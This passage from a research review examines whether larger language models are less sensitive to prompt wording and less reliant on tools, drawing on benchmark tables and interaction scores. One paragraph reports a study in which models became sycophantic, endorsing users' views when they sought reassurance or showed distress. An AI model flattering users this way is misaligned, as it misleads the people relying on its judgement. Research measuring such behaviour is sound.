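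The commercial models are hard to rank by size because their developers do not publish parameter counts. GPT-5's results are also unusual. Padding hardly affects it, but ten of the other 12 alterations each lower its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. These include spaces around punctuation, which lower Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points. Such similar losses from such different changes hint at a common cause, perhaps how the model ran under that setting, rather than trouble with any particular kind of wording.

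Romanou and colleagues repeated part of the test with small models from three other families on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA. Phi-4-mini dropped by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 7.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. On these three benchmarks, the effect of size on sensitivity to word-level noise also reverses within Llama 3.1, with the small model losing 5.0 points and the large one 6.5. GPQA is especially hard for small models, and a model that already scores close to chance has few points to lose.

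Only two of the larger models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, were tested on tasks with written answers. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, word-level noise cut Qwen3's score from 37 to 1 per cent and Llama's from 48 to 2 per cent. The models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding lowered Qwen3's score from 65 to 20 per cent and Llama's from 54 to 49. There are no smaller models to compare them with, but the results show that models with 32 and 70 billion parameters can still be very sensitive to prompts.

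### Changes inside the model

The most systematic evidence that larger models are less sensitive to prompts comes from Qin and colleagues, who tested 50 open models from six families. They measured whether a model combines the words of a question in the same way when the template around the question changes, rather than how many answers it gets wrong.

The researchers first take a multiple-choice question, keep the template fixed, and replace some of the words in the question and options with a neutral mask token. They record the log-odds the model gives to the correct answer, and repeat this for every possible selection of words to mask. A question with n words has 2ⁿ such selections, so ten words require 1,024 runs.

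The next step separates the effect of a group of words from the effects of its parts. Their example is the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's log-odds for the answer "beginner" are −2.0 with both words hidden, −1.5 with only "green" visible, −1.8 with only "hand" visible and 1.0 with both visible. On its own, "green" adds 0.5 and "hand" adds 0.2. Together they add 3.0, so the interaction between the two words is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.3.

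For a set of words S of any size, with v(T) as the log-odds when only the words in T are visible, the interaction is

I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where |S| is the number of words in S. For the two words above, this gives 1.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 2.3. Adding up all the interactions, plus the log-odds with every word hidden, recovers the model's output exactly. Qin and colleagues also calculate a second type of interaction, which takes effect when any one of the words is present and does not need them all.

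Most interactions are close to zero. The researchers rescale the strengths so that the strongest has a value of 1, and keep those above 0.1 under at least one of the two templates they are comparing. If an interaction has the value a under one template and b under the other, its contribution to the sensitivity score is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

This value is 0 if nothing changes, 0.67 if the interaction's strength doubles and 2 if its sign reverses, so that a combination that used to favour the correct answer now counts against it. The final score averages this value over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. The main tests used five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

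Within each model series, the score fell as the number of parameters grew, on both ARC and MMLU. Qin and colleagues found the same trend on open-ended instructions, and also when they paraphrased the prompts or reordered the instructions. The 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, one of the largest models, had the lowest score overall. Because the method begins with log-odds, the ceiling effect cannot explain the trend as it can for accuracy.

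Even the steadiest model was not very steady. The scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75 on a scale that ends at 2. A model would score 1.27 if every important interaction kept its sign but became about four and a half times stronger or weaker.

Larger models had more stable interactions among small groups of words, up to a third of the words in the question. Interactions among more than two-thirds of the words were the least stable to begin with, and they improved little with size. If these larger groups matter most on questions that depend on many details at once, size would help least on those questions, but Qin and colleagues did not test this.

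They also found that instruction tuning, worked examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture lower the score. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than dense ones even when the two had similar numbers of active parameters. This may be because a small change to the template can send the same words to different experts. If a developer makes a model larger by switching to a mixture of experts, the change in architecture might therefore offset some of the drop in sensitivity that comes from size.

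The score compares relative changes, so a shift in a weak interaction counts for much more than an equal shift in a strong one. A move from 0.11 to 0.01 contributes 1.67, while a move from 0.90 to 0.80 contributes 0.12. If larger models rely on fewer and stronger interactions, their scores could fall for that reason alone. The ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers varied the 0.1 threshold between 0.05 and 0.20, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The score correlates with how consistently a model chooses the same answer, but it cannot be converted into a number of wrong answers.

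### Separators and picture questions

Su and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a much narrower change. Many benchmarks put several worked examples before the question, and the team changed only the separator between examples. They tried 30 separators, including a comma, a hash sign and a line break. To study size, they compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on three multiple-choice tests.

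They conclude that the larger model is just as brittle. In a variant of the experiment, they added a line naming the separator to the prompt. The table gives the difference in score between the best and worst separators, in percentage points, for both versions. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores for each separator.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 8B, separator named | 70B, separator named |
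|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 |

Without the extra line, the larger model has a smaller range on two tests and a larger one on CommonsenseQA. The standard deviation supports the paper's claim better, because it also rises on MMLU, from 3.7 to 4.1 points. The CommonsenseQA result may be partly due to guessing. With its worst separator, the small model scored 22 per cent on a test with five options, where guessing would score about 20 per cent, so it had little room to score lower. The large model's scores ran from 35 to 75 per cent, all well above that level.

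On CommonsenseQA, sensitivity grows with model size under the bare prompt but falls steeply with size when the prompt includes a line naming the separator. The added line cuts the large model's range by more than half and raises its average score from 52 to 78 per cent. It also raises the small model's average, from 30 to 58 per cent, but widens its range, because some separators now work very well and others still do not.

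The scoring method also affects this comparison. Su and colleagues scored the open models by the probability assigned to each option, which Hua and colleagues blame for many large swings in scores. GPT-4o had to write out its answers, and its MMLU score still ranged from 33 to 79 per cent. However, the standard rule for extracting answers did not work on GPT-4o's responses, so Su and colleagues had to write a new one. Some of that range could come from responses that the new rule misread.

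One study of multiple-choice questions about pictures found mixed results on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) used 48 formats, combining four kinds of option label, four punctuation styles for the label and three ways of separating the options. It also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position could not affect the result. It compared model sizes on V*Bench, a test with high-resolution images.

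In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the variation fell from 7.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 2.6 for the 32-billion one, according to the paper's text. In the paper's table, the smaller model's lowest and highest scores differ by 9.1 points, so the fall may be larger than stated. In the Gemma 3 family, the range rose from 3.9 points at 4 billion parameters to 5.9 at 27 billion. The nano and mini versions of GPT-5.2 both had a range of 4.2 points, although mini scored about ten points higher on average.

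The format could also change which model in a family did better. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL model beat the larger one under seven of the 48 formats. The larger Gemma model was more sensitive to format than the smaller one, but still beat it under every format.

Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the variation to the tokenizer. When the prompt contains "(A)", some tokenizers join the bracket and the letter into one token, so the prompt never shows the letter "A" by itself, which is how the model must answer. Several models scored lower under formats that caused this. It never happened with Gemma 3, which varied least of the seven models in the main study. This fits the suggestion in the first section that some sensitivity comes from a component that small and large models share. The tokenizer cannot explain why the larger Gemma varied more than the smaller one, since neither had the problem.

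### Reasoning effort

A model that reasons before it answers might recover from a typo or an odd layout, because it can restate the question to itself. Romanou and colleagues tested this on the same six benchmarks by comparing Claude Opus 4.5's answers with and without written reasoning under three kinds of word-level noise: typos, deleted common words and extra spaces.

Reasoning raised accuracy on the original questions from 92.0 to 93.0 per cent and reduced the average loss caused by noise from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points. This reduction is small, though statistically detectable because the analysis covered nearly 250,000 answers. It is even smaller in log-odds, where the loss is about 0.33 without reasoning and 0.32 with it. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from the higher starting score.

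These figures are not comparable with Claude's 6.49-point drop in the main table. That drop is for the single worst alteration and gives each benchmark equal weight. The reasoning analysis averages over three alterations and leaves out every question for which the program could not find an answer in the response, with or without reasoning. A model that stops following the answer format under noise would therefore look steadier in this analysis than in the main one.

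Romanou and colleagues' explanation is that noise also damages the reasoning. GPT-5 rated the written reasoning from 0 to 100 for coherence and completeness, and its ratings were just over two points lower on altered questions. Correct answers tended to come with better-rated reasoning. But the rating prompt included the correct answer, so GPT-5 could have rated reasoning that led to it higher, despite an instruction to ignore whether the model was right.

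This compared some reasoning with none in one model. It doesn't show what happens when a model reasons for much longer, or whether reasoning helps small models more than large ones. GPT-5's results don't show either of these things, because the study ran it only at minimal reasoning effort. Romanou and colleagues describe those results as a lower bound on its performance. More reasoning might reduce its drops as well as raise its scores.

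### Where the results diverge

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring sensitivity in percentage points. The next table converts the comparisons within model families to log-odds, which are less affected by a model's usual score. The rows for noise and padding give the drop from the original prompt to the worst alteration, and the other rows give the difference between the worst and best formats, so the numbers are only comparable within a row. The noise and padding figures are approximate because they are calculated from scores averaged over six benchmarks.

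| Alteration and test | Models | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise, six benchmarks | Qwen3 4B and 32B | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Word-level noise, six benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Padding, six benchmarks | Qwen3 4B and 32B | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Padding, six benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Separator, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.76 | 0.82 |
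| Separator, ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Separator, CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| Separator named, CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 2.01 | 0.94 |
| Option format, V*Bench | Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Option format, V*Bench | Gemma 3 4B and 27B | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Word-level noise reduces the odds of success by about as much for the larger Qwen3 model as for the smaller one. The larger model loses fewer points because it starts from a higher score. On MMLU, the separator's effect on the odds is slightly greater for the larger Llama, although that model's range in points was smaller. The drops in sensitivity with size on ARC-Challenge, in Llama's response to padding and in Qwen2.5-VL are too large for the switch from points to odds to explain.

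Sensitivity also depends on how the prompt is altered. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases lowered the open models' scores by about one point at most, whatever the model's size, so there was very little sensitivity for scale to reduce. Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language. The finding may therefore not hold when people reword the questions. Quotation marks and unusual separators, by contrast, have large effects that vary greatly between models.

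Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested the effect of social cues by giving nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same personal situations in eight versions. In some versions, the user sounded confident, sought reassurance or expressed distress, and in one the prompt told the model to judge independently. They measured how often the model's tendency to side with the user changed, using the pairwise disagreement rate. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made models more agreeable, and the instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. That instruction alters the task, so not all eight versions preserve the prompt's meaning.

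Their results also show why low sensitivity is not always desirable. On open-ended requests for advice, some models had low sensitivity because they were consistently sycophantic, endorsing the user's view under nearly every version of the prompt. A larger model with a lower sensitivity score on such a test might have better judgement or merely a more fixed habit. Huang and colleagues separately report the rate of agreement under a neutral prompt because it is needed to tell which.

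The task can reverse the result even when the models and alterations stay the same. With the same two Llama models and 30 separators, the effect of changing the separator halved from the smaller model to the larger on ARC-Challenge but grew by about a third on CommonsenseQA. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen1.5 14B was robust on CommonsenseQA but the most sensitive of their eight models on MATH. They also found that models were steadier when they gave the correct answer a higher probability, which fits the argument about confidence in the first section. A benchmark's difficulty could therefore determine whether a study finds larger models steadier.

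The effect of size on prompt sensitivity differs between model families, for reasons that nobody has isolated. It went in opposite directions for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, which were tested on the same pictures and the same 48 formats. Most families in these studies were tested at only two or three sizes, so the direction depends heavily on which sizes a researcher chooses. For example, the losses from padding for Qwen3, in log-odds, are 0.36, 0.80 and 0.33 at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Sensitivity more than doubles between the first two sizes and then falls by more than half, so a study of only two of these models could have found either trend.

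## Whether larger models depend less on tools

Researchers measure tool dependence in three ways. Tool gain is the score with a tool minus the score without it. Removal loss is how much a model's score without the tool drops after developers train the model to use the tool. Unneeded calls are requests to a tool on questions the model can answer without one.

Tool gain and removal loss are easy to confuse because both involve switching a tool off. Suppose a model answers 50 per cent of questions before tool training. After training, it answers 70 per cent with a search engine and 40 per cent without. Its tool gain is 30 points, but ten of those are removal loss, because the model has become worse at answering unaided, and only the other 20 are an improvement on its original score.

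A model can make many unneeded tool calls even when its tool gain is zero or negative. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on the GSM8K mathematics problems. For each model, it classed a problem as simple if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools, and as complex otherwise. ReTool-32B, one of the 16, was trained to write and run code while it reasons. It ran code about three times per problem in both groups, but access to code lowered its score from 98 to 92 per cent on simple problems and from 13.0 to 12.2 per cent on complex ones. Part of the drop on simple problems may be regression to the mean, because the same eight attempts seem to have been used both to class the problems and to measure the score without tools. Still, ReTool-32B shows no tool dependence when measured by tool gain, although it made more calls than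 any other model.

### A controlled comparison of sizes

Earlier results on model size are mixed. Bellam cites one study in which a code-navigation tool helped the largest model most. In another, a search tool made a 1.7-billion-parameter model about twice as good at finding the right files but worse at finding the right function. No previous study of such tools had compared several model sizes from one family, with and without the tools, in the same harness.

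Bellam tested nine open models this way: the six dense Qwen3 models and three from Google's Gemma 4 family. The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from 12 Python projects, each paired with the change that fixed it. The model reads the issue, explores the project and submits a ranked list of places to edit. A run succeeds if the first ten entries cover every function that the real fix changed.

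Each model worked with five sets of tools:

- The basic set searches files for a text pattern, reads files and lists directories.
- A second set adds semantic search, which returns the ten functions or classes closest in meaning to a query.
- A third adds code-graph tools to the basic set. They look up a definition by name and follow links, such as which function calls which.
- The full set has all of these.
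- The placebo set looks identical to the full set, but its semantic search and graph tools return random definitions from the same project.

Every model attempted every task five times with each set, using different random seeds. Bellam fixed the hypotheses, statistical tests and criteria for success before running any of these tasks. The formal registration came after the main runs had finished but before anyone had read the results.

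The table gives success rates with the basic and full sets. The last column, calculated from the two rates, gives the gain in log-odds.

| Model | Basic set | Full set | Tool gain in points (95% interval) | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 (4.4 to 7.4) | 1.77 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 (5.4 to 10.1) | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 (7.6 to 12.6) | 0.75 |
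| Qwen3 8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 (4.6 to 9.0) | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 (4.9 to 9.7) | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 (0.7 to 4.5) | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6% | 22.6% | 8.1 (5.7 to 10.5) | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8% | 25.4% | 6.6 (4.6 to 8.6) | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.2 (−0.6 to 2.9) | 0.06 |

In percentage points, the gain within Qwen3 rises up to 4 billion parameters, stays near 7 points at 8 and 14 billion, and drops only at 32 billion. In log-odds, it falls at almost every step, because the smallest models start close to zero, where each point is a larger change in log-odds. The 32-billion-parameter model gains least on both scales.

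Bellam's registered test compared the average gain of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with that of the largest. The difference was 6.3 points, with an interval of 3.9 to 8.9. The Gemma family gave a similar difference of 6.2 points, but this is weak support because Gemma 4 12B submitted no answer in 55 per cent of its runs, usually because it was still exploring when it reached the step limit. Each of those runs scored zero.

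Even the small gain at 32 billion parameters is uncertain. Its interval excludes zero, but Bellam tested 27 gains at once, and some would look positive by chance. This gain narrowly missed the stricter threshold that corrects for this. On 300 tasks that developers created after all the models came out, the gain was 11.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and only 0.7 for the largest. The difference between sizes is therefore unlikely to come from the large model having memorised old fixes.

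The placebo separates the effect of the information from the effect of having more tools. For most models, the placebo's random results were no better or worse than the basic set, but they lowered the scores of two small models, Qwen3 1.7B by 2.0 points and Gemma 4 E2B by 4.4. The full set beat the placebo for every model except Gemma 4 12B, including by 9.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 2.1 for Qwen3 32B.

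Semantic search provided most of the useful information. Adding the graph tools to it produced a clear further gain only for Qwen3 14B. Semantic search itself uses a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to compare the query with the code, so some of the tool's apparent contribution comes from that model's knowledge.

Small models gained partly because the tools also helped them with the answer format. Qwen3 4B produced at least one valid location in 44 per cent of its runs with the basic set and in 83 per cent with the full set, whose tools print locations that the model can copy. Among runs with a valid location, the gains of the Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters shrink to between 2 and 3 points and are no longer statistically clear.

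That comparison is also flawed, because it includes only runs that produce a valid location, and the tools affect which runs do. Checking whether the model named the right files is fairer because it requires no special format. By that measure, tools raised scores by 15.2, 17.1, 18.2, 12.7, 4.4 and 2.4 points across the six models, ordered by size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The gain falls more steeply beyond 4 billion parameters here than in the main results, so formatting cannot explain the decline.

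The larger gains did not let the small models catch up. On a bigger sample of 1,250 tasks, Qwen3 4B with the full set scored 4.6 points below Qwen3 32B with the basic set. Bellam had decided beforehand to call the two comparable if the shortfall was reliably under 5 points, but the result did not meet that criterion because the data could not rule out a shortfall of 6. The shortfall also varied with how Bellam worded the instructions.

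### Finding the code and acting on it

A tool can help only if it shows the model something it would otherwise have missed and the model then acts on it. Bellam measured the two conditions separately. Exposure is the share of runs in which any tool showed all the code that needed changing. Qwen3 32B reached 63 per cent exposure with the basic set of tools, and the full set added only 7 points. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, the full set added about 24 points.

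To test how well models act on what they are shown, Bellam ran a scripted text search before the model's first turn. In one condition, the ten lines of output included the definitions of the functions that needed changing, and the other lines were random. In the control condition, all ten lines were random. The difference in success between the two conditions measures how much seeing the definitions helped each model.

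| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure with the basic set | 27% | 37% | 63% |
| Exposure with the full set | 51% | 61% | 70% |
| Gain from showing the answer, all tasks | 6.9 points | 16.4 points | 21.4 points |
| Gain on tasks where the basic set never showed the answer | 7.7 points | 20.3 points | 27.7 points |
| Conversion rate | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The conversion rate adjusts for how often the model would have seen the code anyway. For each task, Bellam took the share of runs in which the basic set failed to show the answer, then fitted a line relating this share to the gain from the scripted search. A rate of 0.40 means that the gain rises by 4 points for each 10-point rise in this share. The largest model therefore benefits least from the full set of tools, even though it makes the best use of an answer it is shown.

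The fourth row of the table shows the same pattern without the fitted line. There were only 101 tasks whose search Qwen3 32B never solved, compared with 261 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so those 101 were probably the hardest. Qwen3 32B still gained more than three times as much as the smaller model from being shown the answer.

These measurements came after Bellam had read the main results, so they are an explanation of the trend, not a registered test of it. The scripted search may also help in ways other than exposing the code, since it raised Qwen3 32B's success by 16 points even on tasks where the model found the code in every run without it. The right functions probably stand out more when the model sees them at the start in a list of ten than when it finds them among many pages of code.

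Exposure and conversion together account for only part of the gains. Multiplying the exposure that the full set adds by the conversion rate predicts gains of about 2, 6 and 3 points for the three models, compared with measured gains of 7.7, 10.1 and 2.6. The prediction correctly identifies the model size with the largest gain but greatly underestimates the gains of the two smaller models. Help with formatting could account for some of the rest.

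A further experiment confirms that the gain comes from seeing the needed code. Bellam gave the models the full set of tools but replaced every line in the added tools' output that showed this code with a random line. This lowered the score of Qwen3 1.7B by 7.5 points, Qwen3 4B by 8.4 and Qwen3 32B by 2.9, roughly all that each had gained from the added tools.

### When the model cannot find the answer alone

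Headroom depends on the harness as well as the model. Bellam repeated the comparison in a second harness, where the model explored the project by typing commands into a shell and could use the same semantic search and graph tools as extra commands. The tools added 12.8 points for Qwen3 4B and 10.2 for Qwen3 32B. The 32B model's gain was about four times its gain in the main harness.

This is probably because the large model searched less successfully in the shell. By a stricter count of exposure, it found the needed code in 12 per cent of runs with plain shell commands and 25 per cent with the main harness's basic tools. A researcher using only the shell might have concluded that size has little effect on how much a model gains from tools.

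These results suggest that tool gain should fall with model size when large models can find the information themselves, and could rise when only the tool has it. Bellam did not test this directly. If no model could answer a set of questions alone and a tool showed the answer to 60 per cent of them, the conversion rates above imply that the tool would add about 5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 14 at 4 billion and 24 at 32 billion. Models of every size depend completely on a tool for facts such as today's weather, as the first section noted, but they may differ in how often they turn the tool's output into a correct answer.

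*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) provides some support for this inference. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One test, FinQA, requires calculations based on companies' financial tables. Without tools, the smaller model got 5 per cent of the questions right in at least one of five attempts, and the larger got 9 per cent. When a prompt told the models to use tools on every question, they scored 38.4 and 56.2 per cent. The tools therefore added at most 38 points for the smaller model and at least 47 for the larger. On GSM8K, which both models mostly solve unaided, tools added about one point for the smaller model and almost nothing for the larger. This evidence is limited to one model family at two sizes, and the published scores do not separate how often the tools showed the answer from how well the models used it.

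Reasoning before each step also reduces the gain. Bellam ran the main comparison with Qwen3's reasoning mode off. With it on, the gain fell from 10.1 to 5.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 7.3 to 4.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model, so the difference between these two sizes nearly disappeared. Bellam did not test the 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning on. The main result may therefore not hold for models that reason at length.

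Bellam's study also covers only one kind of task, finding the code to change. This is the first step in fixing an issue, and better searching might not produce more fixes. In a small follow-up, Qwen3 32B fixed only two of 100 issues even when given the right files, which is too few to tell whether the tools help with repair. The study tests no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Developers of frontier models publish scores with and without tools, but those models differ in far more than size.

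### Calls to tools that are not needed

Zeng and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently make fewer tool calls. Larger models would make fewer calls if they used tools only when needed, because they can answer more questions alone. The 16 models averaged 0.93 calls per simple problem. The rate fell with size in Qwen3 (0.56 calls at 8 billion parameters and 0.37 at 32 billion) but rose in Qwen2.5 (1.03 at 7 billion and 1.47 at 32 billion). It rose most between the two sizes of ReTool, from 1.19 to 3.09.

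How often a model called tools also depended little on whether it could answer the question without them. Zeng and colleagues estimated this ability by running each question 1,024 times without tools, on a mixture of GSM8K and much harder competition problems. Models called tools about as often on questions they nearly always got right as on questions they usually got wrong. Two of the models, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 3, often made no calls on the questions they were least able to answer. A more capable model will therefore not make fewer calls unless it also learns to call tools selectively.

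Training has a much clearer effect on tool dependence than model size does. Developers often teach tool use by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training also strengthens any unnecessary tool calls in those attempts. Zeng and colleagues found that the number of calls grew by 65 per cent during such training. When they also rewarded efficient tool use, calls fell by 67 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 61 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

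Kumar and colleagues get a similar result by assigning credit differently. Their method trains part of the model to estimate, at each stage of an attempt, the chance that the final answer will be correct. The method then credits each tool call with the change in that estimate, so a search that raises it from 0.3 to 0.7 gets 0.4, while a search on a question the model would have got right anyway gets almost nothing.

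They compared this method with the earlier Search-R1 on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of five unaided attempts before training, the Search-R1 version still used tools 83 per cent of the time. The version trained with the new method used them 39 per cent of the time and was more accurate (87 per cent against 77). The difference between these two models of the same size is greater than most of the differences between sizes in this section.

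Counting unneeded calls misses the cases where a model needs a tool but doesn't call it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mistake in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They ran each question ten times without tools and treated a tool as needed if the model gave any wrong answers. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

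| Test | Model | Called a tool when needed | Called a tool when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3 4B | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3 8B | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | −6 points |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 4B | 40% | 34% | 7 points |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 8B | 32% | 18% | 14 points |
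| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 17% | 9 points |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 21% | 22 points |

The rate of unneeded calls does not vary consistently with model size. The larger Qwen3 model made them three times as often as the smaller one on arithmetic, but about half as often on TruthfulQA. The difference between the two rates varies more consistently with size. In all four comparisons, the larger model's calls were better matched to its needs, although the two Llama models come from different releases. Even so, the best-matched model, Qwen3 8B on arithmetic, used the calculator on nearly half of the problems it could reliably solve unaided.

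Cheng and colleagues also looked for the source of these mistakes inside the models. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other predicted whether it would call one. For Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the first probe was right in most of the cases where the model made the wrong choice. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about whether a tool was needed, but this information did not determine whether they called one.

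Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. For example, longer arithmetic expressions are harder, so a probe that detects length could predict need fairly well. The probes were indeed less successful on TruthfulQA, where difficulty is hard to judge from a question's form.

The information is still useful. When the researchers forced a tool call whenever the probe indicated need and blocked it otherwise, Qwen3 8B's mistaken choices fell from 42 to 9 per cent on new arithmetic problems and from 30 to 20 per cent on TruthfulQA.

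### Tools with no obvious use

In all these experiments, the model knows what each tool does. In *LOMEKWI*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) studied models that have to find out what the tools do. They gave Qwen models long-division problems and between 4 and 20 tools with names such as "tool_k". Every tool had the same description, which said only that calling it might or might not help. In principle, one tool would return the answer and the others nothing.

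In the actual runs, every tool returned "no result". The researchers then treated each tool in turn as the working one and counted it as found if the model had called it before submitting an answer. They call this score "recognition". Because the tools were indistinguishable, the score is the share of tools the model tried.

In the Qwen3.5 family, recognition fell from 0.29 at 2 billion parameters to 0.10 at 4 billion, 0.05 at 9 billion and 0.02 at 27 billion, mostly because the larger models had less need for tools. Over the same range, the overall success rate rose from 46 to 88 per cent because the larger models did the division themselves. The largest model solved 157 of its 180 problems without a tool, and the smallest solved 35 that way.

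The results for the older Qwen3 family are more worrying. Recognition peaked at 0.93 at 8 billion parameters but was only 0.06 at 32 billion. The largest model hardly tried any tools, even though it solved no problems by hand and so needed one. In Qwen2.5, recognition rose to 0.72 at 3 billion parameters and fell to about 0.15 at 14 and 32 billion.

The large models could search for the working tool. When the prompt added that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, recognition rose to 0.60 for the largest Qwen3.5 model, 0.85 for the largest Qwen3 and 0.89 for the largest Qwen2.5. With this prompt, the Qwen3.5 scores were U-shaped, at 0.42, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.60 from smallest to largest model. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models overestimate their arithmetic and give up on the tools too early. They base this on tool-call counts and a reading of transcripts,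 and did not test it by changing the models' confidence.

The same researchers saw a related pattern in a game where the model must open locked doors. It can keep searching for keys at random, or combine two objects to build a machine that produces any key it needs. When they already held the right objects, larger models built the machine less often than smaller ones did, although larger models generally won more games. Building the machine also uses up actions, so a model that skips it has not necessarily made a mistake.

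### Training with a tool and then removing it

Researchers have studied removal loss much less than the other two measures. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model on questions about the positions of objects in photographs. The model had a tool for zooming in on part of a photograph. During training, its use of the tool fell from about 20 per cent of attempts to about 2 per cent, while its accuracy rose to 59.2 per cent.

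An otherwise identical model that had no zoom tool during training or testing reached 58.1 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool works like scaffolding, which helps the model learn and then becomes unnecessary. Training that encouraged the model to explore more varied approaches provides better evidence for this. It raised accuracy to 62.9 per cent with the tool available, although by the end the model used the tool in only 3 per cent of attempts. Without the tool, the same training reached 57.8 per cent.

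The ban covered training as well as testing, so these figures do not show what happens when a trained model loses its tool. Accuracy would probably fall only slightly, since the model had almost stopped zooming by the end of training. A version trained with a bonus for zooming used the tool in every attempt and scored 59.9 per cent. Removing the tool from that version might have lowered its score much more, but the study did not test this.

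Kumar and colleagues took tools away from their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models after training. They compared the trained models with the originals on GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA, all without tools. The trained models' scores were within 0.3 points of the originals' at both sizes. GSM8K is the most informative of these tests because the models had practised its problems with a code tool, and their scores showed no measurable loss without it.

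Another test forced the models to call a tool on 200 questions they could answer unaided, and replaced the tool's result with something useless. An empty result lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 2.5 points and the smaller model's by 3.5. An irrelevant passage lowered both scores by 6.0 points, and garbled text lowered them by 7.5 and 8.0 points respectively. However, the larger model started from a higher score, and in log-odds it lost slightly more to garbled text (0.51 compared with 0.41), so there is no sign that size protects a model from a broken tool.

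These tests are not enough to support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that their training does not create tool dependence. None of them measures how well the trained models answer, without tools, questions that call for several searches. The models learned to use tools mostly for such questions, and a loss of unaided ability would be most likely to appear there.

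## How tools and prompts affect each other

The experiments described so far change either the prompt or the tools, but the two are hard to separate because adding a tool also changes the prompt. According to *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), the model receives only a tool's name, a description of what it does and the parameters it accepts. The prompt also has to explain how to call the tool. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Function calling with Gemma* that Google's documentation for its Gemma 3 models recommends two prompts for this. Both describe the tools in the same way but specify different formats for the calls.

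Adding a tool can change a score in two ways. The tool may return useful information, and its description may change the model's behaviour even if the model never calls the tool. Rewording a question may also change whether the model calls the tool, so a tool gain measured under one wording might be quite different under another.

### When an unneeded tool is available

Paturi and colleagues measured how a tool affects answers to questions that don't need it. They wrote 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten subjects, with one tool per subject. The first question in each pair needs the tool and the second does not. In chemistry, where the tool looks up the properties of substances, one pair asks first for the boiling point of benzene and then for the electrical charge of a neutron.

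Six models answered the second question of every pair with and without the tool. The prompt did not tell them whether to use it. They answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5 per cent with it available. The last column of the table shows the effect of an extra instruction, which is described below.

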